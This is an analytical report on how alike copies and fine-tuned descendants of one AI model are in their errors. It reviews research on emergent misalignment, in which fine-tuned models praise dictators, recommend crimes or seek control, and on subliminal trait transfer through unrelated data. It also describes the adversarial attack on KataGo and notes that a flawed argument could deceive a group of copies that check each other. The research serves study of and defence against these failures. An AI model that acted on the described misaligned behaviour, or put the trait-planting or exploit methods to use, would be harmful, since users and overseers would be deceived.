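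Even current language models that were trained separately can make similar errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reports error correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 within model families and 0.4 to 0.5 across them. But *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found the most similar errors in a Gemma model and a large Qwen model, which come from different companies. Two Qwen models of different sizes made less similar errors. The most useful pairings in that study combined a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with a more decisive one, regardless of family.

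Shared mistakes matter most when one descendant reviews another. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model mark answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Models of different sizes don't have the same weights, so the study didn't test descendants of one base model, but a reviewer from the same base could easily have the same bias.

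### Small lessons with wide effects

Brief training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on many others. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful examples of one kind makes a model behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same kind of code as material for a security course.

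The direction of this drift may come from the base model, even though the narrow lesson affected behavior far beyond its subject. In an ordinary Qwen model, Nadaf identified patterns of internal activity that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Suppressing these patterns throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers without fine-tuning. Three descendants trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports had nearly the same internal pattern, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with a baseline of 0.11.

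Those three descendants learned about different subjects but changed in much the same way, which supports the view that copies stay alike. The result comes from a single 14-billion-parameter model, and suppressing the patterns also stopped it from learning the narrow behaviour. In Nadaf's own runs with insecure code, the educational version produced at least as many misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.8% to 5.2%), so they did not reproduce the original contrast.

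Other studies also find that the base model helps determine the outcome. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's internal activity before narrow training to predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterward. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that some components played a similar role in separately fine-tuned models, so activity from one model could partly replace activity in another.

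The training data still influence how a model changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice gave harmful recommendations. Descendants can therefore acquire different faults, but an organisation wants them to lose the faults they share. None of these experiments taught a descendant a better way of reasoning and tested whether the improvement spread as widely.

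### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Companies often train one model on text that another has written. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that this can pass on traits that the text never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design and repeated part of it:

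1. A prompt tells a copy of the base model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal.
2. The teacher writes thousands of number sequences, and a filter removes anything that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers.
3. A second copy, the student, trains on 10,000 of these sequences.
4. A control student trains on sequences from a copy that had no such prompt.
5. Both students answer questions about their favourite animal.

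The control shows whether training on numbers alone changes the answers. In both the original experiment and the repeat, students generally named the teacher's animal more often than the controls did. The largest effects in the repeat involved politicians. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. An automated classifier could barely distinguish numbers from a teacher that favored pandas from ordinary ones. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals, and a model from Mistral showed almost no effect.

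A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point would matter. Let the teacher's weights be θ0 + Δ, with a small Δ, and let the student start at θ0. On any input, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ (Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped). To see whether this step goes towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

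Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, even if the input has nothing to do with animals. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that shared starting weights are necessary, because teacher and student must connect the same preference with the same odd pattern of numbers.

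They now appear helpful but not necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small Pythia models that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control, and how far those students typically exceeded their own control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in those students |
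|---|---|---|
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Fine-tuned descendants of one base model belong in the first row, where the effect is by far the strongest. In a second model family, OLMo, the gap was smaller (9.6 points within a model and 2.5 between models with different starting weights and data). Pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities rather than from text it had written. Most of the detailed tests measured animal preferences in models with only 160 million parameters, so the results may not apply to the research habits of a leading model.

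Kishino and colleagues found that Pythia models with different seeds treat ordinary text almost identically, yet these models pass on hidden preferences poorly through number sequences. Similar data may therefore be enough to make two models behave alike, while this kind of transfer depends more on having the same weights.

Specialists that train on each other's writing could lose some of their differences without anyone noticing. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that when the first student model acquired a trait, the trait faded only slowly over several generations of students. A search for the teacher's exact trait could miss the transfer, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes pick up a related trait instead.

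### What it would take to match separately trained models

On the scale for ordinary text, two descendants with unrelated changes would each have to move about 1.1 bits per byte from their base to be as far apart as two models picked at random from all types. That is nearly three times the median distance that fine-tuning moves a model. But an organisation could reach this distance by teaching one descendant to write like a lawyer and another like a poet, which would not make their errors any more different.

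For the descendants to make different mistakes, each would need training data that corrects a different weakness of the base. A chemistry specialist might learn about a chemical interaction that was missing from the base's training data, and could then catch an accounting specialist's error about it. The two might still misread a statistical result in the same way if neither had trained on statistics. Training them with the same scoring system or on the same model's answers could also give them new shared mistakes.

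The descendants would also have to remain accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8 on one set of questions. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of three leading judges alone (93.3%). Some of the extra independence came from extra mistakes, as it did with careless personas.

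We don't know how much further training it would take to make descendants of one base model less alike. The Pythia experiment suggests that a great deal of training would do it. Models that started from the same random weights but saw all their pretraining data in a different order passed on preferences much more weakly than copies of one trained model did. Long further training on largely separate collections of text would probably make descendants differ more than a few thousand examples would, but it would cost much more and might erase useful skills.

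The standard for descendants to match also varies, because separately trained models are often far from independent. Their errors correlated at 0.24 among the small judges, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude in forecasting. Descendants might match the 0.82 figure without being usefully diverse. A proper test, which none of the studies above ran, would train specialists from one base on different data, give the same new questions to them and to equally accurate models from other bases, and compare the error correlations within each group.

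## Failures that no prompt removes

An organisation that keeps its model's weights fixed can only change what its copies read. A failure that survives every change of context will affect all the copies, however different their assignments and memories are. To state such a claim precisely, we need a set of prompts and a small threshold ε. A failure persists over the set if

P(right answer | weights, prompt) < ε for every prompt in the set

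The set of prompts has to exclude any that give the answer away, because otherwise almost no failure would count as persistent. It might contain every way of rewording a question without adding information, or every persona. Personas barely changed which medical cases the copies got wrong, but the same copies might have done better with a textbook in their contexts.

No finite test can cover all prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible prompts of only ten tokens. Testing can therefore disprove the claim that no prompt removes a failure, by finding one that does, but it can't prove the claim. If 1,000 randomly chosen rewordings of a prompt all fail, we can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of such rewordings work, but an expert might still write one of those few on the first try.

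### Telling a small chance from none

A single prompt raises a similar problem, because a copy that fails once may succeed with another seed. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts succeed at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 500 | At least one success in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 39% | nearly 100% |
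| 0.01% | 5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five hundred attempts can easily distinguish a 1% chance of success from no chance, but they would usually all fail if the chance were 0.01%. When all k attempts fail, the 95% upper limit for p is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is 31% after eight failures, 17% after 16 and 0.6% after 500. The right threshold ε depends on how many copies there are, because ten thousand copies could make use of a 0.01% chance, provided that a test can pick out the one right answer.

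A short run of failures is often weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models with their versions from before a round of reinforcement learning, using eight attempts per problem. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the later version had solved, and only 3.5% of these differences held up after new attempts and a reading of the solutions.

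Choosing problems by how models performed on them can also mislead. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) chose eight problems that two models had failed in all 16 attempts and a third had solved at least once. The third model's success rate on these problems fell from 9.4% to 3.6% with 256 attempts, because the selection had favoured problems on which that model had been lucky.

Very long runs have the opposite weakness because random guessing eventually works. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of including it. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a set share of attempts succeed.

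Some problems remain unsolved after many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) lists which of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics contest a small Qwen model solved at least once. The model solved 23 before reinforcement learning and 19 afterward, and those 19 were all among the original 23. Neither version solved the other seven. Newer models have since solved far harder problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level mathematics problems. A persistent failure in one model may therefore reveal little about models in general, but every copy of that model still has it.

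### Missing knowledge, missing skill and unused skill

A copy may fail because it lacks a fact, because it can't carry out a necessary step, or because the prompt doesn't lead it to use a skill it has. One way to tell which is to give it one kind of help at a time. If it gets the right answer once it has a missing fact, it already had the skill. If it needs only a hint about where to start, it already had the facts and most of the skill. If it has all the facts and a good start and still fails, it probably lacks the skill.

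Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, did this with a number puzzle called Countdown. The player must combine given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, one solution is 4 × 7 − (9 − 5). For any way of starting, which might be "4 ×",

P(solve this way) = P(start this way) × P(finish, once started)

They trained a small Qwen model on the puzzle with reinforcement learning and compared an early version with a late one. The success rate on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of puzzles the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 59.6% to 38.5%. Together, 256 copies of the late version would thus solve fewer puzzles than 256 copies of the early one.

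The late version failed all 2,048 attempts on each of 33 puzzles that the early version had solved. By the formula above, its chance of solving each one was probably below 0.15% per attempt. Zhou and Li then inserted a workable first number and operation into its failed attempts. It went on to reach a correct solution 17.6% of the time, compared with an estimated 4.4% for choosing the remaining steps at random. Some of this recovery may have come from continuing a failed attempt, because restarts without a hint also succeeded 11.7% of the time.

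The evidence is clearer for 28 openings that the late version never used in 320 attempts. When Zhou and Li supplied these openings, it completed them 52.9% of the time, about as often as the early version had. The model could still complete solutions that began this way, but it had almost stopped starting them itself. Asking it for a different valid method only raised the share of all possible solutions it found from 11.1% to 12.5%.

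So the failure persisted with ordinary prompts but not with prompts that supplied an opening. Zhou and Li used a program that knew which openings could work. An organisation could do without such a program here, because four numbers and four operations give only 16 openings, and each of 16 copies could take one. Research problems rarely come with such a short list of possible openings.

### Facts that are absent, hard to recall or stored one way round

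The clearest case of missing knowledge is a fact that was absent from training. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually reproduce it in at least one of two tests that showed the text leading up to it, and as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it correctly without that text.

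GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when they answered immediately, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned in writing first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but not recalled, compared with at most 20% of those they had not stored. So most of these models' errors were failures of recall, which a better prompt might fix. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages but recalled only 63.3% of those without reasoning.

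In smaller models, a stored answer can be almost impossible to draw out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. On 56% of questions, every answer was wrong. The researchers trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the models' internal activity. On 9% of questions, it ranked the correct answer above all the wrong ones, although the model had never produced that answer. On such questions, a thousand copies given the same prompt would all fail, even though their shared weights contain useful information about the answer.

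If a fact is missing from the model's weights, every copy lacks it unless its prompt supplies it. This gap is easy to fix, since one document in the context may be enough. The difficulty for a team of copies is knowing when to look. If the weights lead every copy to give a confident wrong answer, none of them may search for the right one.

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model that had learned "A is B" often couldn't answer a question that started from B. For instance, a model might correctly name the Boardwalk club as the venue of the band Oasis's first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig there.

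Recent models still show this, but only mildly. Calderon and colleagues found that when GPT-5 answered immediately, it recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Reverse questions were no harder than the originals when the answers were multiple-choice, which suggests that the models had learned the connection but had trouble producing the answer.

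*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found signs that models store the two directions of a fact as separate entries, even when training has taught them to answer both ways. This could still fit the results for GPT-5, because text on the web often states a fact in both directions. Changing the training data can reduce the problem. Ma, Huang and colleagues raised a small model's success on reverse questions from almost zero to 50% in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), and *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders made the two directions almost equally accurate.

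### How text is split into tokens

Software splits text into tokens before a model processes it. All copies of a model use the same splitting rules, but other models may use different ones. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), Claude splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini and Grok split it into five. The model receives a number identifying each token, not the token's letters. This is the usual explanation for why chatbots miscounted the r's in "strawberry" in 2024.

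Tokens make counting letters harder but not impossible. As *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out, the number of r's in a word such as "strawberry" is the sum of the r's in its tokens, and a model could in principle learn how many each token contains. An agent that can run code doesn't need to learn this, because it can count the letters with a one-line program.

Subtler tokenization errors remain. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested models that predict what a program will do. One task was to split the text "a-.-.b" at the last "-.". On its own, "-." is a single token, but the software groups the characters differently in the longer text, so that token doesn't appear there. The model failed to find the separator and gave the wrong output. Every copy of the model would receive the same misleading tokens.

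Tokens don't explain all of these failures, however. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that models counted lists of random strings better than lists of the comparison items, although the strings had about four times as many tokens each. The models' mistakes clustered on particular even numbers. In one test with 11 items, a Qwen model answered "12" 85% of the time. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the number of letters in a word explained failures on spelling tasks much better than the number of tokens.

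When the splitting does cause an error, rewording the prompt can sometimes remove it. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives examples where replacing a badly split word with a synonym improved the result. These failures persist across prompts that contain the same string, but a prompt that expresses the same meaning in different words may avoid them.

### Favourite numbers, names and style

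Mode collapse can be so strong that resampling has almost no effect. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

People have favourite numbers too, though their preferences are weaker. When psychologists asked 1,770 people for a number from 0 to 9, 28.4% chose 7. GPT-4o chose 7 in 97% of calls when the range was 1 to 10.

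In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) avoided sampling error by computing the exact probability that a model gave each number. Training to follow instructions made the choice less even in all 15 pairs of models that allowed a comparison. In the most extreme case, a small Gemma model choosing from 1 to 30 gave 17 a probability of 1.000 when its answer had to begin with "Answer: ", so no practical number of seeds would produce a different answer.

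The favourite number varies between models. On the range from 1 to 100, five other model families tested by Jang and colleagues preferred 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. This is better evidence of a blind spot than failure on a hard exam question would be, because other models given the same request make different choices. In practice, a thousand copies of one model told to pick one of ten experiments at random might nearly all pick the same one.

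Rewording the prompt didn't solve the problem. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o target probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, and tried eight ways of asking for one choice at a time, including pointing out its bias and having it reason step by step. On average, each method put at least 43% of the answers on the wrong options. When the model was asked to describe the whole distribution instead, only 3% was misplaced. An organisation can therefore have a copy state the probabilities and use ordinary software to draw from them.

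Changing a prompt's language can have a larger effect than changing its wording. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Kimi-K2.5 was asked for a random whole number from −10 to 10, its choices were fairly even in English, but in Chinese it always gave the same number. simplycurious.blog's *How I tried to build a crowd of AIs* reports that small models also missed different factual questions in different languages. But when a model was wrong in both languages, it chose the same wrong answer 53% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, so translation changed which questions it missed more than which wrong answers it chose.

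Favourite names yield to prompts more easily, since a list of names to avoid is usually enough to produce others. (As with the numbers, the prompt has to exclude each favourite in turn.)

It's less clear whether a model's style persists. Tieman and Markou used file compression to look for shared patterns in the writing of 38 models, since two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among pairs of models with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among the least similar pairs. Differences in meaning showed no such relationship. A model's writing therefore carries some trace of how it makes mistakes, but the study did not test whether a prompt could remove it.

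The blog's author also told four small models to avoid the obvious answer when inventing things. About 90% of their words changed, but the ideas stayed much the same. Asked to connect a moth with the phrase "move your ass", all four still wrote about a moth and a flame. The four models have different weights, so shared weights can't explain why they had the same idea.

### One attack that beats every copy of KataGo

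The failures described so far arose without anyone trying to cause them, but an opponent can also search for one. The best-known example involves KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers kept KataGo's weights fixed and trained a second program to beat it. The second program learned to let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then capture the whole group. KataGo misjudged the danger until it was too late.

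KataGo has no prompt, but it can search more positions before each move, which is roughly like giving a language model longer to reason. The attack still worked when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. A thousand copies of KataGo would all misjudge the same group of stones, so a vote among them would be unlikely to help.

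Other Go programs had the weakness too, so it didn't come only from KataGo's particular weights. But human players handle these positions easily, so the weakness still counts as a blind spot by this report's definition.

KataGo's developer tried to repair this weakness by adding positions from the attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the version from December 2023. The developer added more positions in February 2024, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Both win rates were lower than those against the original program, so the training had reduced the weakness but not removed it.

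The example is also relevant to copies that check each other's work. Someone who wants to deceive the whole group may need only one flawed argument that exploits a weakness in their shared weights.

### Failures that come from the setup

Other failures look just as hard to remove but come from the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

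ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two setups differ for an earlier model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets too long. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
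|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More effort helped a lot on the standard setup, but never as much as changing the setup did. Changing the setup doesn't only help OpenAI's models. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, got 99.95% from Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with 30.16% on the standard setup.

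A researcher who tried a thousand prompts on the standard setup might have concluded that many of the games were too hard for GPT-6 Astra. But the prompts would all have failed because they shared a way of handling memory, not because the weights lacked the skill. Testers should therefore vary the memory, tools and context length as well as the wording before attributing a failure to the weights. A better setup does not make copies more diverse, however, because it improves them all in the same way.

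## What identical twins and cloned animals show

Identical twins start life with the same genes and become two different people. People who expect copies of an AI model to diverge can argue by analogy that one set of weights might produce a thousand different researchers. The strength of the analogy depends on how different twins become and on what makes them differ, since that cause may be absent in copies of a model.

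### How twin studies work

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. The simplest model divides the variation in a trait into three shares that add up to 1: h² for genes (the heritability), c² for the surroundings that twins share, and e² for everything else, including measurement error. If the effects of genes simply add up, the correlations within pairs are

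r(identical) = h² + c²

r(fraternal) = h²/2 + c²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves h²/2, so

h² = 2 × (r(identical) − r(fraternal))

c² = 2 × r(fraternal) − r(identical)

e² = 1 − r(identical)

Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues (2015), in *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, combined 2,748 publications on 17,804 traits, from height to religious belief. The average correlation was 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins. The formulas then give 0.60 for genes, 0.04 for shared surroundings and 0.36 for everything else. (The original studies' own estimates averaged 0.49 for genes and 0.17 for shared surroundings. Polderman and colleagues put the gap down to the way each study chose its statistical model.)

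The table applies the formulas to three groups of traits from that collection. "Higher-level cognition" is the group closest to intelligence. The last row covers choice of work and comes from *Heritability of Working in a Creative Profession* (Roeling, Willemsen and Boomsma, 2016), a study of 6,755 Dutch twins.

| Trait | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genes | Shared surroundings | Everything else |
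|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-level cognition | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | about 0 | 0.53 |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Working in a creative profession | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

Only 2.6% of the Dutch twins had a creative profession, so the figures in the last row are less certain than the others. *The Molecular Genetic Architecture of Self-Employment* found that self-employment had a heritability of 0.39 in Swedish twins.

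The typical difference between two twins is √(1 − r) times the typical difference between two strangers, where r is the correlation between twins. For cognition, this is √0.29, or 54%. For personality in identical twins who grew up together, it is √0.53, or 73%, though some of that difference is measurement error.

Twin studies may exaggerate the effect of genes. *Heritability of personality*, a review of many studies, found an average heritability of 0.47 in twin studies but 0.22 in studies of other relatives and adopted children. Some of the resemblance between twins may also come from contact with each other. *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes* (Card, Rothstein and Yi, 2026) studied the part of American twins' pay that depends on the employer, and found that its heritability fell substantially after excluding twins who worked for the same firm. AI copies that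 share a forum can likewise settle on one approach.

Twin correlations also differ from error correlation, because they measure how similarly twins rank on a trait rather than whether they get the same questions wrong. They can only detect traits on which people vary. If everyone fell for the same optical illusion, a twin study would find nothing, because there would be no variation to divide between genes and surroundings.

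### Why twins differ

The case for drift rests on e², the share of variation due to influences that make twins differ. In *Nonshared environment* (2022), the psychologist Robert Plomin looks back on a 1987 paper he wrote with Denise Daniels on why children in the same family are so different. They concluded that growing up together does little to make children alike in personality or mental health, and that most environmental influences affect siblings differently. The journal printed 32 commentaries. None of the commentators disputed this conclusion, but they disagreed widely about the causes.

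Researchers then spent thirty years looking for those causes, with little success. The main candidate was parents treating their children differently. In a study of 4,000 pairs of twins, parents' reports about their children's surroundings from preschool to adolescence explained only 0.2% of the non-shared variation in behaviour problems at age 21. Large single events don't explain much either. When researchers interviewed pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had had major depression, just one pair traced the difference to a single event, a motorcycle accident.

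Plomin now takes seriously what he and Daniels had called "the gloomy prospect", that the causes are mostly random. They might be many tiny experiences, or differences in how two people perceive the same event. Or they might have nothing to do with experience. Chance affects how neurons connect as a brain grows, and cells mutate as they divide, so identical twins differ by about five early mutations on average.

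This weakens the argument from twins to copies, which depends on the assumption that twins grow apart because they lead separate lives, as copies with separate assignments would. If much of the difference between twins comes from chance in brain development, copies have no equivalent, because loading the weights onto a second machine reproduces the finished model. The closest parallel is retraining a model from a different seed, but that produces a new model rather than a copy. Even so, small Pythia models trained from different seeds handled ordinary text almost identically.

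### Forty mice in one enclosure

Animal experiments can control both genes and surroundings much more tightly. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints the best-known one, a 2013 study by Freund and others. In it, 40 female mice, so inbred that they were almost genetically identical, lived for three months in one large enclosure with several floors, connecting tubes and nesting boxes. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went.

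The researchers measured exploration by roaming entropy, which uses the same idea as the entropy of a set of answers, except that each p is now the share of time a mouse spends near one antenna. A mouse that stays in one corner scores low, even if it runs around a lot there, and one that spreads its time evenly across the whole enclosure scores high.

The researchers divided the three months into four periods and kept a running total for each mouse. Between the first period and the last, the variance of these totals rose 22-fold. That increase overstates how much the mice diverged, because the gaps between running totals grow even if the mice's habits don't change. If each mouse had behaved in every period as it did in the first, the gaps would have become four times as large and the variance 16 times as large.

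Other experiments still support the basic finding. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* followed 38 mice for 12 weeks and compared their average scores in each period, which avoids the problem with totals. The differences between the mice grew here too, as some kept exploring at a steady rate while others explored less and less. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* reports a similar divergence among 18 mice in a different enclosure.

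In the 2013 experiment, mice that had roamed more widely also had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation (a correlation of 0.46). Total movement showed no such link. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* proposes a feedback loop to explain this: exploring changes the brain, the changed brain leads the mouse to explore differently, and a small initial difference grows. Pólya's urn works similarly, with notes in place of neurons. But the mice's scores in the first period did not reliably predict how fast their totals would rise afterwards, so luck probably mattered later on as well as at the start.

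The mice lived together, which makes it hard to say what made them differ. Perhaps some became bold because others had already become timid. In *Association between exploratory activity and social individuality in genetically identical mice*, Freund, Brandmaier and colleagues (2015) found that among another 40 mice in a second enclosure, those that roamed most widely tended to investigate other mice less. This fits a social explanation, but the roaming itself could equally have led them to investigate others less.

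### Clonal fish raised apart

The Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish, avoids this difficulty. Amazon mollies are all female and give birth to clones of themselves. The young need no parental care, so a researcher can separate them on the day they are born. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, raised 31 fish alone from birth. Another 31 spent their first week in groups of four, and 32 spent their first four weeks that way. At seven weeks, the researchers put each fish in an open tank four times and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

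They wanted to know whether the fish differed consistently, or whether any fish might swim far on one day and not on the next. Repeatability separates the two:

R = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

R is 0 if the differences between fish are due only to momentary chance, and 1 if every fish always behaves in its own fixed way. It was about 0.3, even for fish that had lived alone since birth, and living with other fish early in life made no detectable difference.

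To find out when these differences begin, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, photographed 26 separated fish every three seconds during daylight for their first 70 days. The fish already differed on the first day, when the repeatability of their swimming speed from hour to hour was 0.65. Those early differences predicted behaviour ten weeks later and grew gradually in between. Something before birth, or in the few hours before the fish reached their tanks, probably caused the early differences.

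*Born This Way* (Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this to the mothers. The study followed 107 fish from 13 mothers for four weeks, about half of them in water that carried the scent of a predator. The scent made the fish slower and kept them closer to shelter, but they differed from one another as much as the fish kept without it did. Which mother a fish came from explained 66% of the variation in swimming speed, while consistent differences between individual fish explained 6%. For time spent near shelter, the figures were 2% and 27%. The 2022 experiment had found no effect of the mother, but it had only eight mothers and far fewer young. Some of the individual differences it found in swimming speed may therefore have been differences between broods.

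These experiments suggest that animals with identical genes and nearly identical surroundings can still behave differently, because slight differences in their starting states can last and grow. None of the experiments tested whether the animals made different mistakes or solved problems in different ways.

Repeatability would be a good way to test copies of a model. Two copies that answer a question differently may differ only in their random seeds. If researchers put the same questions to each copy several times, lasting differences between the copies would produce an R above zero. For copies with the same context and no notes, R has to be zero apart from sampling error, because nothing lasting distinguishes them. Chance events early in a fish's life can affect it for the rest of its life, but the randomness in one of a copy's answers doesn't affect its later answers unless notes or further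 training preserve the effect.

### Twins at birth and duplicated adults

Genes carry no memories or opinions, so identical twins each learn a language, a trade and a view of the world separately. A model's weights hold everything it learned in training, including facts, habits of argument and preferred methods. Copying a model is therefore more like duplicating an adult, as in Hanson's stories of copied workers, than like the birth of twins. Two duplicates of a 40-year-old chemist would start with the same 40 years of education and prejudice. In this respect, the figures for twins probably overstate how much copies will diverge.

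Experience also changes a twin's brain physically. *How Musical Training Shapes the Adult Brain* describes a study of identical twin pairs in which one twin had practised music for an average of 4,220 hours more than the other. The musical twins had a thicker cortex in a network that links hearing and movement, among other differences, although none of them was a professional musician. Because the twins shared their genes and early surroundings, practice is the most likely cause. An AI copy's notes don't change its weights, so only fine-tuned descendants, or agents with their own adapters, resemble the twins in this respect.

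But an organisation can change a copy's context much faster and more radically than anyone can change a person's surroundings. Nobody can give a twin another person's memories overnight, as Alisch and colleagues did with their agents. So the differences between twins don't show the upper limit on how differently two copies can behave. The change is also much easier to undo, since an organisation can delete a copy's memory but a twin can't undo ten years of violin practice.

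### A society of clones

In *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, the essayist Gwern complains that science fiction treats human clones like AIs copied in a computer, when real clones would be identical twins born at different times. Gwern imagines a world where people reproduce by cloning and everyone belongs to a clan of genetic copies, and expects it to be "much more predictable yet more diverse" than ours.

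A clan of clones could predict much about its newest member because it would have long experience of people just like them. It would know which illnesses to watch for, and its teachers would know which explanations its children misunderstand. Since clones vary less than strangers do, a clan could also run 10 to 100 times as many experiments of the same quality with the same number of people. However, the results might apply only to that clan. Gwern compares them to cancer cures that work in mice. Organisations that use AI already have something like this advantage. An instruction that corrects one copy's bad habit will probably help all the others, but it may be useless for another company's model.

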